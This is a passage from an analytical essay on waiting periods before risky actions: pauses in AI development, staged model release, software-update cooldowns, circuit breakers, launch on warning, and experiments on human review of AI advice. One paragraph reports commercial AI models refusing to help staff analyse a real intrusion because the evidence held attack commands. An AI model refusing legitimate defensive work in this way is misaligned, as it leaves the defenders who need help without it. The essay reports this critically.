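| Computing power moves from capability research to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

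Serving customers has some value here only because Gan assumes companies learn about safety from models in use. Even the most productive pause does more harm than good near the end of the 18 months, because the current model is already dangerous and little later danger is left to prevent.

In Gan's model, a year's pause at the start, with safety research at its usual pace, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This isn't evidence that pauses work, because both percentages are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose m to produce the 40% figure. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

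Pausing early is best in this example because everything the company learns from a weak model also protects it from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, and safety research becomes three times as productive, the best time to start a year's pause moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 44.8 points from a pause at the start.

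Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly danger and delay. In the example, the company has to reduce the final model's state hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even if all its computing power goes to safety. The regulator allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

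One result seems to contradict the condition. A year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This is because the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. But Gan assumes that the danger of a step doesn't depend on speed. If rushed steps are more dangerous, the added danger could cancel the benefit.

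### Giving defenders a head start

A company that withholds an AI model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies this problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and no one can take back. It compares four policies: keeping access under the company's control, giving selected defenders access before the public, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with minimal restrictions. Defenders are people who protect computer systems, for example by finding and fixing security flaws.

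For the policy that gives defenders early access, Commey adds up the model's benefits before and after publication, then subtracts the losses. The *delay cost* is a fixed amount for each year the public waits. The *harm accumulated before release* is the damage attackers do during that time, with a substitute or by misusing the restricted model. This harm is greatest when attackers have a substitute and defenders have not yet put protection in place. Publication causes further harm, including a one-time loss because nobody can take the model back.

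The harm before release is a state hazard, while the permanent loss comes from publishing. Commey discounts future gains and losses at 35% a year, so a permanent loss counts only about 55% as much if publication happens 1.72 years later. Part of the calculated benefit of waiting therefore comes from the discount rate and would remain even if defenders did nothing with their early access.

To gain a real head start, defenders have to deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders deploy at rate a, attackers find substitutes at rate b, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is:

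[a/(a + b)] × (1 − e^(−(a + b)τ))

In Commey's main example, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A six-month window succeeds about 60% of the time, and extending it to 1.72 years raises this only to 72%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it hardly helps.

With the main example's values, the best policy is a 1.72-year window, which scores −1.067 on Commey's welfare scale. Immediate publication with safeguards scores slightly lower, at −1.112, and permanent control scores −1.459. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

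Several assumptions can reverse the ranking:

- **Who can find a substitute.** If attackers take five years on average to find one and defenders take eight months, publication adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers after a year. If attackers are the faster group and the model is equally useful to both, publication adds more to the defenders.
- **How many new attackers publication would create.** Some people would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and permanent control was best in 2.5% of those with the least misuse of this kind and 38.2% of those with the most.
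- **How much people gain from open access.** Permanent control was best in 31.5% of the combinations with the smallest benefits from openness, but only 6.5% of those with the largest.

The result also depends on the range of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used a narrow range and in 32.3% when the range was wide. These percentages reflect the inputs chosen and aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

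There is some evidence that restrictions can delay defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. According to Commey, those models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. This incident shows that the problem exists, but not how often it happens or how long the delays last.

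### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the danger of waiting is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The patient may gain from waiting for a better surgeon but could die first.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the probability that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases remaining life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold is high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the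 highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research lower the risk over time. Let P₀ be the risk of catastrophe today and s the rate at which it falls. If D₀ is the annual death rate before launch and D₁ the rate after a successful launch, the best delay in years is:

t* = (1/s) ln[P₀(D₀ + s) / (D₀ − D₁)]

If the ratio inside the brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

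| Annual reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When research is very slow, more people die during a delay than the delay saves. Very fast research removes most of the risk within a couple of years. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace.

Bostrom, however, expects progress in safety research to be uneven. He thinks it would speed up once researchers had the finished system to study, staying very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year before slowing down. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system during the pause, they should adjust the launch date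 to the results, moving it earlier if the system passes and later if it fails.

This appears to conflict with Gan's preference for pausing early. The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from weaker systems. In Gan's analysis, a later pause is best when stronger models make research more productive and earlier knowledge loses its value, conditions close to those Bostrom expects.

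Bostrom also lists ways a badly run pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, or continue in secret. Computing power and algorithms may improve during the pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous advance when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent if officials keep finding reasons to extend it, just as Electric Elves kept postponing a meeting. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he says his analysis does not by itself support a particular policy.

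### Who counts

Bostrom's results depend on a *person-affecting* premise, which here means that only the interests of people who exist now count. About 170,000 people die every day, so a long delay is very harmful on this view. On an *impersonal* view, the lives of possible future people also count. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, but ordinary deaths during a delay would not.

Bostrom leaves a full impersonal analysis for later work, but notes his 2003 finding that even very long delays could be best on this view if they lowered the risk of extinction. To illustrate the difference with his formula, suppose that the danger of waiting is a 0.1% annual risk (an invented figure) of extinction from other causes, and that a successful launch would end this risk. With an initial AI risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at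 launch falls from 19% to about 1%.

Someone could therefore accept all of Bostrom's estimates of the danger and the rate of progress and still reject his short pause.

### The same comparison for a single action

Gan's condition has the same form as the rule for choosing the length of a hold. But the safety knowledge in Gan's analysis protects against every later model, while checking whether to wipe a server may prevent only one mistake. The harm still ahead is therefore usually smaller for a hold, so there is less to gain from waiting.

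The danger of waiting can also grow over time. In the earlier example, where the best hold was 4.2 hours, delay cost a steady $500 an hour. If the hourly cost starts at $500 but doubles every two hours, as it might when an intruder spreads through a network, the best hold falls to about 2.5 hours. If it doubles every ten minutes, the best hold is about 27 minutes. In a car, the danger can grow within a second, as it did when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018.

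An owner can sometimes reduce this danger without taking the irreversible step. Disconnecting the server from the network limits what an intruder can do, and the owner can reconnect it if the alarm was false. The software could disconnect the server immediately and delay only the wipe. This wouldn't be safe if the server ran a hospital's patient monitors, because disconnecting it could do serious harm before anyone had checked the alarm.

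## Theory: how other people respond to a known delay

An intruder who knows that security software waits an hour before wiping a server can plan to finish within the hour. The calculations so far leave out how knowing about a hold can change people's behavior. In practice, the owner chooses a wait and everyone affected then decides how to respond, as in a game where one player moves first.

The owner should therefore judge a hold by what it achieves after other people have responded. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) applies this approach to a laboratory that commits to a waiting period before releasing an AI model. It works out how attackers and defenders would act during a wait of a given length, then looks for the best length for the laboratory. In its example, the best wait gets shorter as delay becomes more expensive and longer when the new model is a bigger advance.

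### Bypass

Suppose that a share b_m of mistaken actions and a share b_c of correct actions skip the hold. Nobody can catch a mistake that skips it, and a correct action that skips it loses no time. If we ignore false cancellations, waiting is better when:

p(1 − b_m) · r(d) · H > (1 − p)(1 − b_c) · c(d)

If the two shares are equal, the harm prevented and the cost of delay shrink by the same proportion, so a hold that was worthwhile remains worthwhile. But if the shares differ, the bypass can make the hold much better or worse. In the earlier example, a 4.2-hour hold prevented about $7,010 of expected harm per action and cost about $2,070 in delay.

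| Who skips the hold | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $7,010 | $2,070 | $4,940 |
| 90% of correct actions, 10% of mistaken ones | $6,309 | $207 | $6,102 |
| Half of each | $3,505 | $1,035 | $2,470 |
| 10% of correct actions, 90% of mistaken ones | $701 | $1,863 | −$1,162 |

The last row shows the case where deceived people are the main users of an override. Suppose a bank holds large payments overnight but releases them at once if the customer confirms that they know the recipient. Most honest customers are in no hurry and let the hold run, but a fraudster who wants the money quickly tells the victim over the phone to confirm, a risk that the Reserve Bank of India has raised. If every victim overrides the hold and no honest customer does, the left side of the condition is zero and the right side is unchanged.

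An attacker can also invent an emergency to get around a delay. Many software projects now use a *cooldown*, a minimum age that a new release must reach before automated tools adopt it. This helps protect them from attackers who slip malicious code into packages, the shared software that other programs rely on. According to Nesbitt, who surveyed these tools, GitHub's update tool Dependabot lets security fixes skip the cooldown, since delaying a fix leaves a known weakness open. But people used to making exceptions for urgent fixes may also make one for a fake fix. In carlana's thread on Lobsters, a programmers' forum, one commenter imagined users reading false news of a vulnerability and overriding the cooldown to install the attacker's release.

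Lists of trusted publishers have a similar weakness. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before updating extensions automatically, but exempts those from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. This saves time on releases that are probably safe, but anyone who steals one of those publishers' accounts also avoids the delay. Nesbitt describes a narrower exception in Cargo, Rust's package manager, where a user who wants a new release early has to name the exact version, so the exception doesn't cover future releases.

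Some people bypass a hold by accident. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson points out that a developer who installs a single Python package by hand, outside a project's settings, gets the newest version immediately. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose four-day cooldown had no effect because the setting's name was mistyped in the configuration file.

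### Outwaiting

A hold catches only mistakes that someone can recognise before it ends, and an attacker can try to make sure nobody does. Malicious code that does nothing for a month will get through a one-week cooldown unless someone finds it by reading the code. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service. It was available on PyPI, the main index of Python software, from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, longer than any practical cooldown would have lasted, and was downloaded 37,100 times.

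Attackers who hide their code better to outlast a hold usually have to spend more on preparation. Suppose people notice a malicious release at a steady rate of h per day, so it survives a hold of d days with probability e^(−hd). A crude attack with an h of 0.5 has a 3% chance of surviving a week, while a careful one with an h of 0.01 has a 93% chance. For an even chance of surviving the week, a release must be able to go unnoticed for about ten days on average. If success is worth G and preparation costs K, the attack is profitable only when e^(−hd)G is greater than K. A longer hold lowers the left side, and hiding the code better usually raises K.

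Attackers also have to wait for their reward, and a stolen account may stop being useful before it comes. Paterson notes that a waiting period gives the package index time to tell the real maintainers about a pending release, which would alert them if they hadn't made it. The attackers behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, avoided this problem by winning the maintainer's trust first. Tanaka and colleagues describe this as a long campaign of social engineering, and few attackers have the patience for one.

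A cooldown may therefore stop most current attacks but work less well against future ones. Nesbitt cites programmer William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to do damage, but those attackers had little reason to go slowly. In another Lobsters thread, quad's *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, the proposal's author mentions cutting a section on how cooldowns favour attacks like the one on XZ Utils.

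Defenders can respond too. A commenter in carlana's thread expected security companies to run new releases on machines with false clocks, so that code written to wait out a cooldown would act early, while the companies were watching. Another suggested that it may help if users wait for different lengths of time. Attackers would then have to investigate each target, whereas with a single standard wait they know in advance when they will find out whether they have succeeded.

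### Free-riding

If everyone waits for someone else to find the fault, it may go unfound. Willison (2026), who recommends cooldowns, says the hope is that attacks "will be spotted by someone else".

In an invented example, active users would detect a bad release at a rate of 0.1 per hour if they all installed it immediately. Automated scanners, which need no users, detect it at 0.05 per hour. If everyone waits, only the scanners can detect the release, and the chance that it survives 72 hours undetected is e^(−0.05 × 72), or about 3%. If the scanners are ten times slower, at 0.005 per hour, the chance is about 70%. The table assumes that the users' detection rate falls in proportion to the number who wait.

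| Share of users who wait | Chance of surviving 72 hours, scanners at 0.05 per hour | Chance of surviving 72 hours, scanners at 0.005 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002% | 0.05% |
| Half | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 34% |
| All | 2.7% | 70% |

The percentages don't show who is harmed. When nobody waits, users find the fault quickly because it has already harmed them. When everyone waits and the scanners are good, about 97% of bad releases disappear before anyone installs them, which is the best outcome in the table. If the scanners are poor, it is dangerous for everyone to wait, because a bad release that survives reaches all the users at once. They would have to wait 30 days instead of three to bring its chance of survival down to the 3% that good scanners achieve.

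With poor scanners, each user is still better off waiting while others go first, so nobody has a reason to volunteer. The people who take the precaution of a cooldown rely on those who don't. This reverses the usual free-rider problem in computer security, as in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), where one user's protection also benefits others, who are then tempted to go without.

Paterson objects that cooldowns turn people who haven't configured one into unpaid testers, who have to be hacked before everyone else can be safe. He would instead have the package index hold every release in an "upload queue", where scanners and willing testers could examine it before it is distributed. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes packages wait between two and ten days before they enter its testing edition.

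Woodruff, whose 2025 essay had popularised cooldowns, replied in carlana's thread. He accepted that waiting is free-riding, but said that it relies on security companies, which make money by finding malware quickly. He said that scanning firms had raised the alarm in recent attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM, and that although some users fell victim, discovering the attacks had not depended on them. Paterson answered that those users had then suffered for no purpose, and that the index should withhold each release from everyone until the scanners have finished. Woodruff agreed that such a queue is the better design but thought it harder to achieve, because the people who run an index would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the queue.

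Both arguments depend on how good the scanners are. A queue puts everyone in the bottom row of the table, where no accidental testers are left to make up for poor scanning. Some evidence suggests that scanners can find malware without relying on victims. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and averaged 2.48 malicious packages and about two false alarms a day. These figures don't measure how many malicious packages it missed or how long a release had been available when it was caught. In the other Lobsters thread, the proposal's author doubted that companies looking for publicity would keep scanning packages that few people use.

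That proposal was to release updates to users in stages, so that the same people don't always bear the risk of updating first. A commenter objected that anyone could still force themselves into the last stage, and that problems would take longer to find as more people did so.

Waiting can also help users who don't wait. If most users delay, a quick attack reaches fewer victims and is less profitable, so there may be fewer attacks in total. Plenty of users still adopt updates early. Only 135 of the 1,462 popular projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study had tried a cooldown by April 2026, although Dependabot made a three-day cooldown its default that July.

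The same problem can arise inside one organisation. If a deletion warning goes to five administrators, each may assume that another has checked it, and the hold may catch fewer mistakes than if the warning went to only one.

### Rushing

People can also act before a hold begins. After US share prices fell by more than 20% in one day in October 1987, exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, called circuit breakers. Regulators hoped that a pause would let investors gather information instead of selling in a panic. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. But this threshold is public, so traders can see a halt coming and trade before it starts.

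Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, models how investors may respond to a possible trading halt. Investors in the model need to trade for reasons of their own and would normally choose the best time to do it. When a halt looks possible, they trade sooner because waiting could leave them unable to trade at all. Fewer people are then ready to take the other side, so each order moves the price further, which can trigger the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

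He also considers a halt that covers both a large market and a smaller one. As traders move to the smaller market, price swings decrease in the large market and increase in the smaller one. A regulator who looked only at the large market might conclude that the halt had calmed trading.

Subrahmanyam takes the investors' need to trade as given. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) derive it from a disagreement between two groups about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. Without a halt, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth.

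In their model, a halt closes the share market for the rest of the day. An optimist who still owes money then can't sell shares if bad news arrives, and may be unable to repay the loan. The optimists therefore repay all their loans by the time the halt begins. The pessimists must be willing to hold the shares the optimists sell, so the price falls to what the pessimists think the shares are worth, however little of the wealth they own.

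Suppose optimists value a share at $105 and pessimists at $90. If the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price without a halt is $102, and the prospect of a halt can lower it by $12, to the pessimists' valuation. If they own only 20%, the price without a halt is $93, and the prospect of one can lower it by only $3. This simplified example shows why Chen and colleagues found that a halt can be most destabilising when there are few pessimists.

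Because optimists foresee this, they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Chen and colleagues measure the magnet effect by comparing the probability of reaching the threshold within a given time with and without the halt. The two probabilities are almost the same when the price is far from the threshold. The gap generally widens as the price gets closer, then vanishes when the price is so close that it would almost certainly reach the threshold anyway. A regulator who uses data from years without a halt rule to estimate how often halts will occur will therefore expect too few, and may set the threshold too close to normal prices.

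The 2017 model assumes a market that already works perfectly, so a halt can only do harm. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that halts tend to make investors worse off overall when people trade mainly to share risk, but can make them better off when people trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

In other models, halts are more useful. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, describes two in which buyers withdraw from a falling market because they can't tell what price they will get. A halt lets orders build up so that buyers and sellers can trade at a common price. It also gives investors who have borrowed money time to find cash before their brokers sell their shares. An overview from the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy nevertheless concludes that most theoretical results count against halts.

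There is some evidence of rushing. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a study by Chen's team of trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index, from 2013 to 2020. Prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached a threshold. This fits the model, but markets that have just fallen sharply may be volatile for other reasons too.

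An experiment can separate the two explanations. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999), in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, set up nine small markets, each with eight students trading for real money in three-minute periods. In three markets, a large price movement could end trading for the rest of the period, in another three it could stop trading for 30 seconds, and the last three had no halts. After adjusting for the time each market was open, trading was more active under the threat of closure than in either of the other groups. But neither kind of halt made a difference to how far prices were from the asset's expected value. The students rushed to trade, but without the price distortion that the models predict. Nine markets are too few to rule out that distortion.

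The experiment suggests that a short halt gives people less reason to rush than a long one. The trigger may matter too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing halts on how volatile prices are instead of how far they have fallen, and calculates that this would weaken the magnet effect. Chen recommends wider thresholds in markets that normally move a lot, such as China's, where regulators abandoned a new halt within days of introducing it in January 2016.

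Rushing is mainly a problem when people can predict what will trigger a hold. Railway's customers gain nothing by hurrying a deletion, because every deletion has to wait. A bank that holds only payments above $10,000 gives customers a reason to send two smaller ones. Subrahmanyam's review describes similar behaviour among large investors, who may place smaller orders to avoid triggering a halt.

### Pre-emption

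A known delay can also give an opponent a reason to attack. The standard example is a country that promises not to launch its nuclear missiles until it has confirmed an attack. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, so an enemy that strikes first might destroy them before anyone gives the order to fire. *Launch on warning* means firing them when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. If the enemy expects this, it can't count on gaining anything by striking first.

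According to the National Security Archive (2019), the US science adviser Richard Garwin saw launch on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence. Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, condemned it in the *Washington Post*. The objection is that a warning may be false, as several have been, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

To compare the two dangers, let F be the yearly probability that a country which launches on warning would do so because of a false alarm. Let r(d) be the chance that a wait would expose the error, and Δq the amount by which a policy of waiting raises the yearly probability of a real attack. If an accidental war would be about as bad as a deliberate one, waiting is safer when:

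F · r(d) > Δq

The size of H mattered a lot for other holds, but it drops out here because both sides of the comparison include a nuclear war. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the other quantities, but a government can reduce Δq while keeping the delay. If enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, for example on submarines that an enemy can't find, the enemy has little to gain from attacking during the delay.

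Critics of launch on warning argue that the United States is already in this position. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* says a president would have between zero and 20 minutes to judge a warning, and that sensors can't tell whether the incoming warheads are armed. According to War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply defending the policy, the critics' simulations of a Russian attack suggest that at least 100 and possibly 200 US land-based missiles would survive. George W. Bush also called the ability to launch within minutes unnecessary while running for president in 2000 (National Security Archive, 2001).

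To make waiting safe, a government has to protect the people who give the launch order and their means of sending it, as well as its missiles. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) considers launch on warning unsafe, but also warns that retaliating after an attack depends on a vulnerable command system. An enemy that could kill the leaders or cut their communications might gain from striking first, even if most of the missiles survived.

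## Experiments on whether waiting improves human review

Even when nobody games a hold, it fails if the reviewer can't see what is wrong with the action. Experiments can measure part of the catch rate, which was an assumption in the theory, by varying how long people have to consider an automated system's answer and counting how often they correct its errors.

In most of these experiments, a system suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers call it *overreliance* when people accept a wrong suggestion and *underreliance* when they reject a right one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that good review means avoiding both. A reviewer who rejected every suggestion would catch every mistake but would also reject every correct answer.

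### Waiting before the answer appears

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, questioned the usual assumption that software should respond as fast as possible. They argued that speed suits a word processor, but that a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps someone decide whether to consider a prisoner for parole.

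In work described in Park's (2020) master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, participants did simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm, and the researchers varied how long the algorithm took to respond. Park reports that when responses were slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) explains that people may read a slow answer as a sign of either care or incompetence. Neither interpretation alone would make them better at telling good advice from bad.

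In interviews, the in-person participants said they had used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's, which may explain the improvement. They could do this because they already had the task in front of them. However, the improvement was smaller for bad advice, and a hold works only if reviewers reject bad advice.

The slower response was not a hold, and it could help only because a person still had the last word.

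*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before they see advice. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

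Two of the designs showed the suggestion immediately. Three others used what the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick, habitual judgments. One displayed a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, then showed the suggestion. Another asked people to answer on their own first, and the last showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

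When the AI was wrong, people identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 27% of the time if they used the forcing designs. The forcing designs also reduced overreliance on the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. But people who had no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the study supports making people think first but doesn't show that a 30-second wait is the best way to do it.

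Across all the meals, accuracy at finding the ingredient was almost the same with immediate suggestions (56%) as with the forcing designs (57%). People did much better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong, so they must have done roughly five percentage points worse when it was right. The extra thought apparently led them to reject some good advice too, which in a hold would mean cancelling correct actions.

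People also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, but the differences weren't significant for the group as a whole. People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire to test whether the benefit depended on *Need for Cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Overreliance on the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing designs mostly help people who already like to think hard. The evidence for this is mixed, because correct identifications rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. High scorers had a clearer advantage when the replacement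 also had to be right.

### More time with the answer in view

In a hold, the system has already decided, and the reviewer usually sees its decision first. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this situation in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, focusing on *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, based on facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so that someone who had learned the task would have good reason to disagree with it.

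People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The experiment was small, with about 94 answers to reversed predictions at each time limit, and the confidence interval for the trend barely excludes zero.

In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI's overall accuracy implies that about a quarter of its predictions in those cases were also wrong. Extra time helped people correct errors they knew how to recognise, but not errors they lacked the knowledge to spot.

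The second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether reviewers should spend more time on the cases where the AI is least confident. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction and 10 seconds for each high-confidence one. Another group had the same time limits and could see whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The researchers withheld three useful facts about each student from the AI so that people could sometimes predict better than it did.

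| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds per case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when its confidence is low | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| AI, more time when its confidence is low, with confidence shown | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time made little difference unless people could also see the AI's confidence. No group saw the confidence without getting the extra time, so seeing it may account for the entire effect. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any group.

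Among the groups that got no explanation, the one given extra time also agreed less often with the AI's high-confidence predictions, 84% of the time compared with 88% in the others. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions made participants think the AI was worse than it was. A bank that holds only its most doubtful decisions for review could give its staff the same impression.

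When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working without it did much better than people who saw its answer, even when both groups had 25 seconds. A longer hold may therefore help less than hiding the system's decision until the reviewer has given their own. Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar design, in which they asked people to answer first, but it did not clearly outperform their other two designs.

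*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested pauses at different moments. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Both groups first answered each question on their own, then saw a simulated AI's answer, made a final choice and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

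A ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers instead added a ten-second wait before the answer, with a message that the AI was thinking, but this did not make people more willing to accept correct advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason's result seems to conflict with Park's finding that people followed good algorithms more when the algorithms were slow. One possible explanation is that Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had already answered the question themselves, so the wait gave them little new to think about. They had also just reported low trust in the AI, and the groups were small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each.

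The researchers also tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates weren't accurate enough to tell when trust was too high or too low. For now, a system that pauses only for overconfident reviewers would probably have to ask them how much they trust it.

### Checking and idle waiting

People don't necessarily use extra time to check. After Rastogi's first experiment, only 15 of the 47 participants said they had frequently used all the time available, although the longest limit was 25 seconds.

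*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people as they answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that gave them some plausible false information. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who relied on the model least read the task carefully and searched the material closely. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task, and some hesitated over false information but accepted it anyway. The time people spend is therefore not enough to show whether they reviewed the information carefully.

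When people choose how long to take, a link between time and outcome also doesn't show that the time caused the outcome. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, those who took longer after seeing the advice were more likely to change their minds, and changed them by more. The paper notes that the extra time may not have caused the change, since moving the slider to a new answer takes time. Similarly, if customers who cancel a deletion tend to do so late in the hold, this doesn't show that a longer hold would lead to more cancellations.

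*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of encouraging people to check an AI's work without making them wait for a set time. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts it produced. A plan lists the steps the AI proposes to take, much as a held action shows what an AI agent is about to do.

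Before accepting or rejecting the work, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions. Others considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both seemed no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so an organisation that chose review questions by staff preference might choose badly.

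The newer studies broadly support the earlier ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a paper on conversations with language models, reports that research shows encouraging people to deliberate can reduce overreliance, though they tend to rate such designs less favourably. But Ghosh and colleagues tested questions, and Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses timed to people's trust. Neither study repeats Park's experiment or isolates the effect of the 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues used. There is therefore stronger evidence that people check better when something makes them think than that waiting alone is enough.

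### Whether people respect a delayed decision more

Waiting periods might also make people more willing to let someone else's decision stand, because they may see less reason to limit the options of someone who has had a day to think about a risky choice. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) tested this with 2,702 people from a US survey panel, each of whom set rules for another person's gamble.

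The gambler could open up to 25 boxes, each containing $20, but one box, chosen at random, would wipe out all the winnings. The rule-maker could cap the number of boxes. Grossmann randomly assigned rule-makers to four versions of the game:

- **Immediate choice.** The gambler chose as soon as they had learned the rules.
- **Delayed choice.** The gambler chose a day later.
- **Revisable choice.** The gambler chose immediately but could change the decision the next day. This is the closest to a hold.
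- **Optional delay.** The rule-maker decided whether the gambler would choose immediately or a day later.

Rule-makers gave no more freedom to people who had time to think. The average cap was 17.4 boxes for an immediate choice, 17.7 for a delayed one and 17.3 for a revisable one. These differences weren't significant, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about one box.

When the delay was optional, 38.7% of rule-makers imposed it. They didn't set looser caps than those who left it out, so they used the delay as an additional restriction rather than as a substitute. Of all the rule-makers offered the delay, 78.0% restricted the gambler in some way, compared with 67.9% of those who could only set a cap. Most still left the delay out, even though the gambler's survey took two days either way.

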